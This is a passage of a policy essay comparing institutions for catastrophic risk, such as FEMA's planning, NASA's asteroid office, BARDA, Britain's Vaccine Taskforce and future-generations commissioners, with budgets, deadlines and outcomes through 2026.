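The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, praised the assessment and pointed out that it does not identify climate change as an existential risk. The assessment finds that any one effect of warming could be devastating locally or regionally but might not amount to a global catastrophe. It also finds no published study suggesting that climate change could kill a quarter of humanity in a single event. But that threshold is very high and counts only deaths. The RAND team included other kinds of harm because they thought deaths alone were not enough to judge whether something was a catastrophe. They also thought warming above 4°C could have catastrophic outcomes.

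Pielke worries more about dangers that few people are watching, and gives the neglect of pandemics before Covid-19 as an example. On that view, the lack of a comprehensive list is a bigger shortcoming than the lack of a total probability. The ten-year cycle makes the missing list a more serious problem, because the next report, due in December 2033, will come soon enough for volcanoes but very late for AI.

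### What happened to the annex and the exercise

As of early December 2026, the assessment is the only one of the main duties with a visible result. No known public record shows that the government completed the annex, held the exercise to test it, or sent Congress the recommendations and final report.

The annex could exist without having been published, because the final law does not require publication and FEMA keeps some of its interagency plans off public systems to protect sensitive information. A national exercise would be harder to hide. FEMA began one in April 2026, which Legis1, a site that follows Congress, describes as a test of whether federal, state and private bodies can coordinate a response, but nothing published connects it with the 2022 act. The Legis1 article also reports that the Congressional Research Service found the government has no formal system for tracking what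 it learns from these exercises, so even a completed test might change little.

The Biden administration had two years to write the annex before the recent upheaval at FEMA began, so the upheaval does not fully explain the delay. Since then, conditions for planning have become much worse. On the fourth day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump called for FEMA to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). More than 4,300 people left the agency in the 2025 fiscal year, 55 per cent more than in the year before. By April 2026 it had 20,968 staff, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning*, and a hiring freeze was still in force.

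FEMA also withdrew its strategic plan in 2025 and did not replace it. GAO found that the agency had cut staff without analysing how many people it needed, and had lost experience and institutional knowledge as people left. The department agreed to produce a new plan but said that FEMA would wait for a confirmed administrator. Cameron Hamilton, the first confirmed administrator of Trump's second term, arrived in August 2026 (Frank 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). This does not prove that the cuts stopped work on the annex, but an agency that has put off its own strategic plan is unlikely to hurry with a difficult document that has no deadline.

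Congress's protection of FEMA has had some effect. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that a plan to halve the agency's workforce violated limits set by Congress (Williams 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half was unlawful*). The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, continued to defend a smaller agency, arguing that investment in technology would let it work with fewer people (Heckman 2026, *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut*). So a statute can help keep an agency's staff in place, but getting a particular plan written requires a deadline and someone willing to enforce it.

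The proposed reforms could bring FEMA closer to the purpose of the 2022 act. A council that Trump appointed recommended in May 2026 that states take the lead in disasters while FEMA concentrates on standards, coordination and "catastrophic support", in the words of KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026). With fewer ordinary floods to handle, FEMA might have more time for extreme events, but it would lose much of the practice and local contact that set it apart from a small central office. David Richardson, a former acting head of FEMA, writes in *Last Chance* (2026) that a leaked agency memo contains a plan to wind down routine disaster aid within six months. He supports the aim but doubts the plan will succeed. He thinks headquarters needs at most 1,000 people, compared with about 6,000 now.

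How FEMA will be reformed is not yet settled. Hamilton told a House panel on 19 November that the agency must be reformed, but gave no details (News From The States, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*, 2026). A bill from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, the *FEMA Act of 2025* (2025), would give FEMA an all-hazards mission that explicitly includes catastrophic incidents. By July 2026 the bill had passed in committee but had not reached a vote of the full House (Davidson, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*, 2026).

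### Whether an agency built for hurricanes neglects prevention

Nobody can prevent a hurricane, so agencies built to deal with them are good at warnings, evacuation, relief and rebuilding. For most of the hazards in the act, however, prevention is possible and could matter more than the response. The RAND team's options for making a catastrophe less likely include reducing the number of nuclear weapons, deflecting asteroids, cutting emissions, avoiding unsafe laboratory work and developing AI more safely. FEMA is in charge of none of these. If it leads the government's work on catastrophic risk, officials may come to treat the subject as a matter of disaster relief.

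A defender can answer that other parts of government already work on prevention. The State Department negotiates on arms and NASA tracks asteroids, and the act lists both as partners. FEMA's job is to plan for what happens if prevention fails, which few other bodies want to do. Planning for the aftermath may be the only option for supervolcanoes, since Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to stop an eruption. Relief could also save a very large number of lives after a nuclear war, because many of the indirect deaths would be from starvation, and food stocks and working transport could prevent some of them.

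This answer is weakest for AI. The RAND team's table of countermeasures lists response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. FEMA could still help where AI made a familiar disaster worse, since a hospital without electricity needs the same fuel whether a storm or an AI-assisted cyberattack caused the blackout. But if people lost control of advanced AI systems altogether, it is hard to see what an emergency agency could do.

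Leaving prevention to other departments also works only if they do it, and the act does little to ensure they will. The Secretary must consult experts on each kind of threat and share their views with the partner agencies, but the act does not require those agencies to do anything to prevent the threats.

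## The case for a specialised body for each hazard

Preventing a catastrophe usually takes skills that an emergency agency lacks. Stopping an asteroid requires finding it years ahead, calculating its orbit and building a spacecraft that can push it aside. Stopping a pandemic requires turning a laboratory result into hundreds of millions of doses. Advocates of specialised bodies conclude that each hazard needs its own organisation, with its own scientists, equipment and contracts. An office that covers every risk can recommend a new telescope, but its staff could not choose between two designs or judge whether the builder's reasons for a delay are valid.

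The same advocates want targets that outsiders can check, such as finding 90 per cent of the large asteroids by a given date. A promise to "improve resilience" is too vague to check. Two American bodies, one for asteroids and one for vaccines and drugs, show how far this argument holds.

### NASA's asteroid office

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come within 30 million miles (48 million kilometres) of the Earth's orbit. In 2014 NASA's internal auditors found that a single executive was in charge of a fragmented set of projects on these objects, and recommended a formal programme. NASA responded in January 2016 by creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the coordination office funds searches for new objects, studies ways to deflect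 them, warns the rest of the government of possible impacts and coordinates with other agencies and countries.

In May 2025 it did this with one full-time civil servant, a contractor and some part-time staff. Its budget was $135.5 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about 8 per cent of the total for the four offices in NASA's Planetary Science Division. Nearly all of that pays for work done elsewhere. Telescopes in Arizona and Hawaii search the sky, the Minor Planet Center collects observations from around the world, and a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates the orbits.

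In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 per cent, up from 24 per cent in September 2014. At that pace, roughly two percentage points a year, it would reach the goal in about 2048. According to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*, Amy Mainzer, the astronomer who leads NASA's next asteroid telescope, told a House subcommittee that the agency missed the deadline because its telescopes were not sensitive enough. The auditors blame a lack of money. The two explanations largely agree, since with more money NASA could have paid for a better telescope sooner.

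NASA missed the target badly, but having one still helped because Congress could see the size of the shortfall. In 2022 Congress ordered NASA to give the new telescope priority and to report every year until the agency reaches 90 per cent. The catastrophic incident annex that Congress requested the same year has no deadline, so nobody can judge whether it is late.

However, the asteroids that matter most for global catastrophe are a kilometre or more across. NASA committed in 1998 to finding 90 per cent of them and had done so by about 2011, five years before the office was created. Most of the office's work concerns smaller objects that could destroy a city or a region.

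The new telescope, NEO Surveyor, will search for asteroids from space, using infrared light. It can detect dark asteroids, which reflect little sunlight but give off heat, and it can search closer to the Sun, where ground-based telescopes detect little. The project needed $174.2 million in 2023 and received $90 million. Its estimated cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the latest planned launch date slipped from 2026 to June 2028. For 2026, Congress gave the project $300 million, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested, according to the Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

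NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) shows the spacecraft's sunshade in a clean room at the contractor BAE Systems in October. The spacecraft could launch as early as September 2027, according to the space columnist Leonard David. The telescope should take 10 to 12 years to reach the 90 per cent goal, finishing between 2037 and 2040, about two decades late. Budget cuts could still delay it. The White House's 2027 request would cut NASA's science budget by 46 per cent, according to Dreier's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (2026), although Congress rejected almost all the cuts proposed for 2026.

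### The deflection test and the asteroid of 2024

The office also paid for the first test of asteroid deflection. On 26 September 2022 the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. NASA chose the pair because astronomers can time the small asteroid's orbit by watching the pair dim as one passes in front of the other. Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit before the impact, and the impact shortened this by about 32 minutes, when NASA had set the minimum for success at 73 seconds.

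The test proved the method, but the push was small. It changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres a second. A push along the direction of travel makes an asteroid reach each point of its orbit slightly early or late, and the difference grows with time. A common approximation for the resulting shift is

d ≈ 3 × Δv × t

where Δv is the change in speed and t is the time between the push and the expected impact. To move an asteroid by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometres, a push like DART's would need about 25 years. A heavier spacecraft or several impacts would shorten that, but a government that finds the asteroid two years ahead may have no good option except evacuation. This is why the search matters more than the spacecraft.

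The office also has its own warning procedure, which did not exist in 2014. When an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, the office must prepare messages for NASA to send to the White House, Congress and other departments. Asteroid 2024 YR4 triggered this procedure in January 2025, as well as the international network's. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 rose to about 3 per cent before falling to almost zero in February 2025.

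Such a rise and fall is normal. With few observations, astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere within a wide region, and the Earth may fill 1 per cent of it. More observations shrink the region, so the Earth fills a larger share of it and the odds of impact rise for as long as the Earth remains inside. Once the Earth is outside the region, the odds fall sharply. The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* notes that small odds of impact are not uncommon for newly found objects. An office without orbital specialists might have issued a warning too early, or stopped trusting the odds when they changed.

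### Why asteroids suit a small office

Asteroids are an unusually easy hazard to monitor. Astronomers can estimate how many exist and catalogue them individually, so the office knows roughly how many are left to find. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can predict its path for decades. The main exception is comets from the outer solar system, which can arrive with little warning.

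It also helps that no industry profits from leaving asteroids on course, no rival state builds them, and they do not adapt to avoid detection. The office can do its job without regulating a company or persuading an army to give something up. Deflection is a little more political. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a country able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. David reports a continuing argument over whether NASA or the military should lead. The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart wants the military kept out of everything except emergency response at home.

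Even with these advantages, the office has struggled inside NASA. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that planetary defence competes for money with missions such as the Mars rovers, in a division whose scientists mostly prefer exploration. NASA's policy office drafted a critical study of the arrangement in July 2023 but never released it, because it expected resistance from senior managers, and NASA closed the policy office in 2025. The Inspector General's office also expected planetary defence funding to drop once NEO Surveyor is built, with no further mission planned. So a specialised body may still need protection from its parent agency, especially if that agency was set up for another purpose.

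### Paying for vaccines before there is a market

Pandemics have few of these advantages. Nobody can list the viruses that will cause the next ten outbreaks, and the best defence is often a product that a private company has to develop. Companies have little reason to develop a vaccine for a disease that is not spreading, because they may never sell it. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), now part of the health department's preparedness office, mainly to solve this problem.

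BARDA uses two kinds of advance contract, often together. Under a development contract, it pays for trials and manufacturing in stages and can stop if the product fails a test. Under a purchase contract, it promises to buy a certain amount for the national stockpile if the product works, sometimes before regulators have licensed it.

Suppose a vaccine costs $300 million to develop and has a 30 per cent chance of working. Leaving other costs aside, a company would need to expect $1 billion in sales from a successful vaccine to break even, since 30 per cent of $1 billion is $300 million. BARDA could promise to buy $1 billion worth, or it could pay half the development cost and promise to buy $500 million worth. The expected cost to the government is $300 million either way, but with the second option the company would lose only $150 million if the vaccine failed, so a small firm is more likely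 to try. Setting these terms well takes people who can judge the chance of success, and a general risk office would not have them.

BARDA also offers prizes. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a competition for drugs that work against whole families of viruses, including those that cause dengue and Zika. In August 2026 BARDA raised the total prize money from $100 million to $150 million and gave nine teams $2.5 million each. Teams must reach milestones to receive later awards. A drug that works against a whole family might work on a virus that nobody has seen yet, which partly addresses the problem that future threats cannot be listed.

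### What BARDA contributed to the Covid-19 vaccines

In March 2020, BARDA committed $456 million to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and in April it committed up to $483 million to Moderna's. Operation Warp Speed, which the government announced in May, combined BARDA's contracts and specialists with the Defense Department's logistics and far more money. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies, so that the programme could still succeed if one approach failed.

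Moderna received about $955 million for development and $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money from the programme but signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, payable if regulators authorised the vaccine. These deals let companies manufacture doses while the trials were still running. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

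The programme aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. It is also hard to say how much later the vaccines would have arrived without the programme. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* notes that companies had huge commercial incentives and that many were willing to invest before any government signed a contract. Pfizer's partner BioNTech also had German public money. BARDA probably made the most difference to Moderna, a company that had never brought a product to market, and to the number of doses ready on the day of authorisation.

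The case for a standing body is that BARDA already had legal powers, contract officers and relationships with manufacturers when COVID-19 appeared. But most of the money and all of the military logistics came only after the emergency began, so Operation Warp Speed's results do not show what BARDA could do on its ordinary budget.

### BARDA since 2025

Specialised knowledge has not protected BARDA from politics. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards of up to $766 million for Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccines. In August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began to wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, the type made by Moderna and Pfizer. Kennedy argued that these vaccines do not protect well against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and influenza. Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, values the projects at nearly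 $500 million and calls the decision a dangerous reversal that puts millions of lives at risk.

Kennedy has a point that the Covid-19 vaccines were much better at preventing serious illness than infection. For pandemic preparation, though, preventing serious illness and producing vaccines quickly matter more than preventing infection. A manufacturer can redesign an mRNA vaccine within days of receiving a new virus's genetic sequence, while the common method of growing influenza vaccine in eggs takes months. Dropping mRNA vaccines makes the country's vaccine portfolio less diverse.

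BARDA's budget was $1.8 billion in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, health officials estimated in July that it needs $33.2 billion over the next three years, including $13.7 billion in 2027. Flat funding would give it $5.3 billion over the same period. The estimate comes from the agencies that would spend the money, and Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations said it did not set out a cohesive plan. Even so, the size of the gap suggests BARDA has far less capacity than its own specialists think it needs.

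### Britain's temporary taskforce

Britain had no equivalent of BARDA in 2020 but built something similar in a few weeks. The government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in the business ministry in April, and in May the prime minister appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, to chair it. Its staff came from the civil service, industry and universities. A panel of four ministers approved the large deals, so the Taskforce did not have to take each one through several departments. By July it had agreed a £5.2 billion programme with the Treasury.

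The Taskforce looked at about 200 candidates and signed deals for seven, of four different types. Its specialists put the chance that any one would prove safe and effective at between 5 and 10 per cent. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one success among seven would be

1 − (1 − p)⁷

or 30 per cent at the low estimate and 52 per cent at the high one. The true figure would be lower if the vaccines shared a weakness, which is one reason to mix technologies. In the event, regulators approved all seven. Either the specialists were far too pessimistic, or they chose unusually well, and one pandemic is too little to tell.

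The UK government review compares the dates on which governments signed for the three most widely used vaccines:

| Buyer | Oxford-AstraZeneca | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 17 May 2020 | 20 July 2020 | November 2020 |
| United States | 20 May 2020 | 22 July 2020 | 11 August 2020 |
| European Union | 14 August 2020 | 11 November 2020 | 25 November 2020 |

The first British date makes the Taskforce look slightly faster than it was, because it marks an outline agreement and the full contract followed on 28 August. On Pfizer, though, the three-month-old Taskforce matched the speed of an American body that had existed for 14 years. This counts against the idea that only a permanent specialist organisation can move fast.

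Britain gave its first dose on 8 December 2020, ahead of the rest of Europe. Baroness Hallett, chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic, summarises her April 2026 findings in *Module 4 Chair's Statement*. She praises the Taskforce's excellent work and cites an estimate that vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. That figure compares vaccination with no vaccination. Without the Taskforce, Britain would presumably still have bought vaccines, but later or in smaller amounts, so the Taskforce itself must account for far fewer of the lives saved. Hallett also credits decades of earlier research, existing scientific networks and a flexible regulator.

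The Taskforce closed in September 2022. The UK Health Security Agency took on its vaccine buying as a permanent function, and the Office for Life Sciences took over its work on domestic manufacturing. Britain also kept a long-term partnership with Moderna, which agreed to build a research and manufacturing centre there. But earlier that year, a private company had taken over the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire, which The Press and Journal describes as a £200 million government-funded base.

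It was harder to keep a single team able to deal with industry. A senior official told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that by January 2025 the Taskforce's duties were divided among an agency and two ministries. In *UK less prepared for pandemic than pre-Covid, former vaccine chief warns*, Sample (2024) reports that Clive Dix, who succeeded Bingham as chair, told MPs that the work on preparing for another pandemic was "literally gone" and that Britain had driven manufacturers away. Bingham made a similar complaint in 2022 and said that the European Union's new health emergency authority was further ahead. Both have an interest in the Taskforce's reputation, but their criticism is consistent with the official account of where its duties went.

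Hallett recommends a compromise, with a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations and new taskforces set up quickly in an emergency. That could work if the panel maintains relations with manufacturers and somebody pays for factories between pandemics, but a panel that only advises would do neither.

### Risks that fall between the specialists

The main objection to specialised bodies is that some dangers fall within no single body's remit. If a criminal used an AI model to help design a virus, BARDA could pay for a vaccine and a government AI institute could test the model, but neither controls the companies that make DNA to order. Other dangers spread between sectors. If a solar storm brought down the electricity grid, a body that forecasts such storms could not restore the power.

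Even a single hazard can involve many agencies and offices. The US planetary defence strategy, which the White House updated in 2023, gives roles to 17 federal bodies. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that some offices inside NASA did not know their responsibilities under NASA's own plan.

Specialised bodies also cannot say whether the government is spending on the right hazards. According to RAND, an asteroid impact causing global devastation happens about once in 10 million years. If such an impact killed a billion people, the average would be 100 deaths a year. A pandemic that killed 7 million people once every 50 years would average 140,000 deaths a year, or 1,400 times as many, yet BARDA's budget in 2026 was only about 13 times the asteroid office's in 2023. This comparison leaves out smaller asteroids and the rest of the government's health spending, and an extra dollar might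 still do more good on asteroids because the search for them can be finished. Someone should compare spending across hazards, but neither body has any reason to do so.

Supporters of specialised bodies can accept much of this. They reply that hazards differ more in their causes than in their consequences, so specialists can handle prevention and a general emergency agency can handle the aftermath.

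The asteroid office already works this way with FEMA. Their first joint exercise, in 2013, led to a recommendation for a formal government-wide working group, which now exists. A small central staff could assign responsibility for hazards that no office covers and compare spending across hazards. The British plan by Ord and colleagues combined specialised bodies with a central staff in this way.

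That reply is convincing for hazards with a technical solution that one body can buy or build. It is much less convincing for nuclear war, where the danger depends on what rival governments decide, and no agency can list the threats and deal with them one by one.

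## The case for foresight units and guardians of future generations

Specialised bodies depend on politicians to fund them between disasters, and the budgets for asteroid telescopes and vaccines show how unreliable that support can be. Some reformers conclude that the underlying problem is political short-termism. In *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, a study of the Finnish Parliament, Koskimaa and Raunio (2020) start from the common view that members of parliament mainly want to be re-elected and so react piecemeal to current problems. Reformers propose a permanent institution to represent long-term interests.

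A new institution leaves ministers' incentives much the same, because the next election is just as close. It can help only by telling politicians something they did not know, as foresight units mostly try to do, or by making neglect more embarrassing, as guardians of future generations mostly try to do.

### What each kind of body can do

A foresight unit studies possible futures and reports its findings to decision-makers. It usually has no power over them. A guardian represents people not yet born, who cannot vote, lobby or go to court. Guardians can usually investigate or criticise what a government is doing now, and some have had much stronger powers.

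| Body | Strongest formal role or power | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Drafts Parliament's reply to the government's report on the future | Does not process bills or budgets |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Advises from inside the Prime Minister's Office | Leaders can ignore the advice |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Investigates public bodies and makes recommendations | The bodies can decline to follow them |
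| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001–2006 | Could delay legislation and initiate bills | Needed the continued support of the parliament it checked |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008–2011 | Investigated complaints and started legal proceedings | Became a deputy to another official in 2012 |

### Finland's Committee for the Future

The Finnish Parliament set up its committee in 1993, during a severe recession that followed the collapse of the Soviet bloc. The country had been unprepared for both. Two members with academic backgrounds, Eero Paloheimo of the Greens and Martti Tiuri of the National Coalition, built a cross-party majority for regular government reports on the future and a committee to respond to them. Many colleagues thought the committee unnecessary because existing committees could look ahead as part of their normal work. Others disliked the idea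 of a permanent committee that didn't handle laws or budgets. Parliament still made it permanent in 2000.

Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 members, drawn from the parties in proportion to their strength, and four clerks. It meets in private, and the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, suggests that this lets members speak more freely. At least once a term, the Prime Minister's Office sends Parliament a report on the country's long-term prospects and the government's aims, and the committee drafts the reply. According to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*, this lets politicians discuss an issue while all the options are still open. The committee also assesses new technologies, gives other committees its comments on the budget and runs projects of its own choosing. It gets much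 of its information from hearings with ministers, official advisers and independent experts.

Because the committee does not handle bills, its members have less reason to divide into government and opposition. Koskimaa and Raunio point out that working outside lawmaking also limits its effect on policy. If it takes up a contested subject such as immigration, its members may start to divide along party lines, as in other committees, but if it avoids such subjects, it could become a "harmless, hardly noticed organ". Extreme risks might suit it better than most topics because all parties want to avoid a pandemic, though they may disagree about who should pay for the preparations.

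### Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

Singapore put its foresight unit inside the executive. According to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Who We Are*, the government began foresight work as an experiment in the Ministry of Defence in the late 1980s. A Scenario Planning Office opened in the Prime Minister's Office in 1995. RSPRC's *The 30-Year History of Singapore's Foresight Planning* reports that Peter Ho, a senior civil servant, founded the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009, and that it has been part of the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office since 2015. Brunswick Group's *What are the odds* puts the centre's staff at about a dozen.

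The government's oldest method is scenario planning. Officials describe several plausible futures and check how a policy would perform in each, so that they do not rely on a single forecast. A port authority might test a plan for a new terminal against one future in which trade grows and another in which conflict closes the main shipping routes. In 2004 the government added a horizon-scanning system, which searches many sources for "weak signals", meaning early hints of a change that most people have not noticed, such as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases.

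The Centre also trains other officials to use these methods, and its handbook, *Thinking About Tomorrow*, includes case studies from inside the government. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2015* (2015) describes growing work with other agencies to turn ideas into strategy, including a project on how automation would affect Singapore's workforce. *The Centre for Strategic Futures in Singapore*, a case study by OPSI, the OECD's public-sector innovation team, presents the Centre as a clear example of how to build anticipation into the core of government. That judgement is about the unit's place in government and does not show that the unit changed a decision. A team in the Prime Minister's Office has a good chance of being heard, but it is badly placed to criticise the prime minister in public.

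### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

A guardian outside the government can be more openly critical. The Welsh commissioner is the best-known example, and United Nations plans for an envoy for future generations rest on a similar idea. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created the Welsh post. The law covers 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards and Public Health Wales (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). These bodies must set objectives that contribute to seven goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal one. In doing so, they must consider long-term needs and how to prevent problems, work with others and involve the public.

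Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years after consulting a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker took over in March 2023. The office received £1.68 million for day-to-day spending in 2024–25, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2025). The economist Calvin Jones compared a budget of about this size with the nearly £30 billion public sector that the commissioner is supposed to guide, a ratio of roughly £1 to £19,000.

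The commissioner can give advice, carry out research and publish a report on progress before each Senedd election. The strongest power is a review under section 20 of the Act, which obliges a public body to provide evidence and to respond to the recommendations. Minnis writes that public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations, while Walker told a Senedd inquiry that they have to respond but don't have to deliver on them. Both descriptions are consistent with the Act, because a body may decline to follow a recommendation if it has a good reason or chooses another course of action.

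Howe used the power twice in seven years. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the result of a ten-year review of the Act, describes a financial reason for this. Reviews are expensive, and the office used to save for them in its reserves, but Walker said that changes in accounting rules now prevent him from holding reserves. He therefore depends on funding from ministers he may want to investigate. In July 2026 he announced a review of energy policy, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026).

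The Senedd's committee found good practice in places but no system-wide change. Witnesses, including Howe, said it was hard to show that the Act had caused any particular decision. Some thought public bodies had learned the Act's vocabulary and carried on as before. Others defended the Act as a slow change of culture still at an early stage. There was broad agreement that the commissioner was good value, but the Auditor General for Wales said a full assessment of the Act's value for money would be difficult, if not impossible.

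The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges and having the Senedd appoint and fund the post by early 2029. The second change would remove the most direct conflict of interest. It would also bring Wales closer to Israel's arrangement, in which the guardian was part of parliament, although this did not protect the Israeli post.

### What happened in Israel and Hungary

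Israel created its commission in 2001. A parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, and the Speaker of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, appointed him. The commission aimed to bring "a dimension of the future" into Israeli legislation, according to its own account, published by the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that campaigns for future generations. The commission's authority covered fields such as the environment, natural resources and science, and it could initiate bills and delay legislation. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)* records that the World Future Council credits the commission with an informal veto. This may be because a delay can stop a bill from passing if it has a fixed deadline.

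The commission closed in 2006, after one term. The researcher Na'ama Teschner, cited by the British charity FDSD, attributes the closure to the commission's cost and to a feeling among Knesset members that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that the commission had gone beyond giving facts and was "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, two academics who gave evidence to the Welsh inquiry, used Israel as a warning against giving a commissioner too much power.

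Hungary's post lost its independence in a different way. Parliament set it up in 2008 alongside ombudsmen for civil rights, minorities and privacy. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) described its powers as strong and very specific. From January 2012, a new constitution replaced the separate ombudsmen with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights (Library of the Hungarian Parliament, *The State Audit Office*). The guardian became a deputy to that commissioner, with a staff of four according to CONVERGE, a European research project. Because the reorganisation covered the other ombudsmen too, it is not good evidence that politicians objected to this guardian in particular.

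The deputy may still use the title of Ombudsman for Future Generations, but under *Act CXI of 2011* can only propose that the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights open proceedings or go to the Constitutional Court. The commissioner must either do so or explain the refusal in the annual report to Parliament. The deputy's influence therefore depends largely on how willing the commissioner is to confront the government. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, criticised how few petitions the commissioner had sent to the court in its *Shadow Report to the GANHRI Sub-Committee on Accreditation* (2021). Krajnyák (2023) is more favourable in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* and thinks the deputy influences environmental protection in Hungary. CONVERGE found that the office had only a limited effect on legislation.

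### Whether they changed preparation for pandemics or AI

To credit one of these bodies with better preparation, one would want to trace a decision, such as a ministry's order for protective masks, to the body's advice. The clearest example comes from Wales and is unrelated to catastrophes. In a written answer to the Senedd's *WQ98173* (2026), the Welsh Government called the commissioner's work a leading factor in creating a duty on socially responsible procurement in 2023. This is more specific than most praise for the office, though it comes from the government that appoints the commissioner. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd inquiry that it was unclear whether the section 20 reviews had led to any change.

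There is no known decision of this kind about a pandemic or advanced AI for any of the five bodies. There may have been some, because ministries' plans and budgets have not been searched systematically and some advice to governments stays confidential. But the indirect evidence is not encouraging. Health boards in Wales had been under the Act for almost four years when Covid-19 arrived, and a law on long-term thinking should have led them to plan for a pandemic. Yet evidence to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee described the pandemic as one of the events that drew public bodies away from their long-term goals. In 2025 the Auditor General singled out the health system as having "some way to go" in applying the Act.

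The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales listed 11 priorities for 2025–26, and neither pandemics nor AI was among them. The closest were a food resilience plan and better management of climate risks. A food plan could be very useful in a global catastrophe, but the commissioner presented it mainly as a way to improve food security and access to healthy, affordable diets. His published notes on ten meetings with ministers in 2024–25 do not mention pandemics or AI either.

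The commissioner's office has since paid more attention to AI. *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026) has a chapter on it, and in November 2026 Walker called for a pause in approving AI data centres until national guidance and safeguards exist (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A countryside charity backed him and wants the pause to last until someone has assessed the centres' combined effect on the environment (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). The pause concerns where data centres are built and what they consume, so even if ministers agreed to it, it would do little to prepare Wales for an accident with an advanced AI system.

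The masks Finland had in stock in March 2020 came from the National Emergency Supply Agency. The Committee for the Future may have encouraged the thinking behind such stocks, but the country's wider preparedness system is much older than the committee. In Rathenau Instituut's *Our foreign partners (6)*, an interview from during the pandemic, a representative of the committee remarked on how much attention the fight against Covid-19 was taking up.

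Singapore is harder to judge. It built its horizon-scanning system in 2004, a year after SARS, which is caused by a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19, killed 33 people there. The outbreak gave hospitals and officials direct experience of an epidemic, and they would probably have prepared for another one without horizon scanning. The project on automation dealt with an advanced technology, but it was about jobs rather than catastrophic risk.

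### Reports that change nothing

Finland partly addresses critics' concern that foresight reports will go unread by requiring the government to produce a report and Parliament to reply. At least some ministers and members must therefore think about the subject every term. Defenders also argue that the work of foresight matters more than the report. A Finnish member of parliament who spends four years hearing experts on the committee may later become a minister, and a Singaporean official who has practised with scenarios may write a better plan for a hospital or a port.

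Governments may read a guardian's advice and still not act on it. Walker recommended that the Welsh Government protect a share of its budget for prevention and increase it over time, and the Auditor General supported the idea. The government rejected it in writing, arguing that earmarking money would leave public bodies less free to manage their own budgets and that spending on prevention is hard to separate from other spending. These are reasonable objections, and local councils had asked for fewer earmarked grants. But Finland pays for its emergency stocks through a similar arrangement. Walker's proposal failed even with the chief auditor's support, which suggests that ministers had no reason to give up control of the money.

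### Whether an unelected guardian is legitimate

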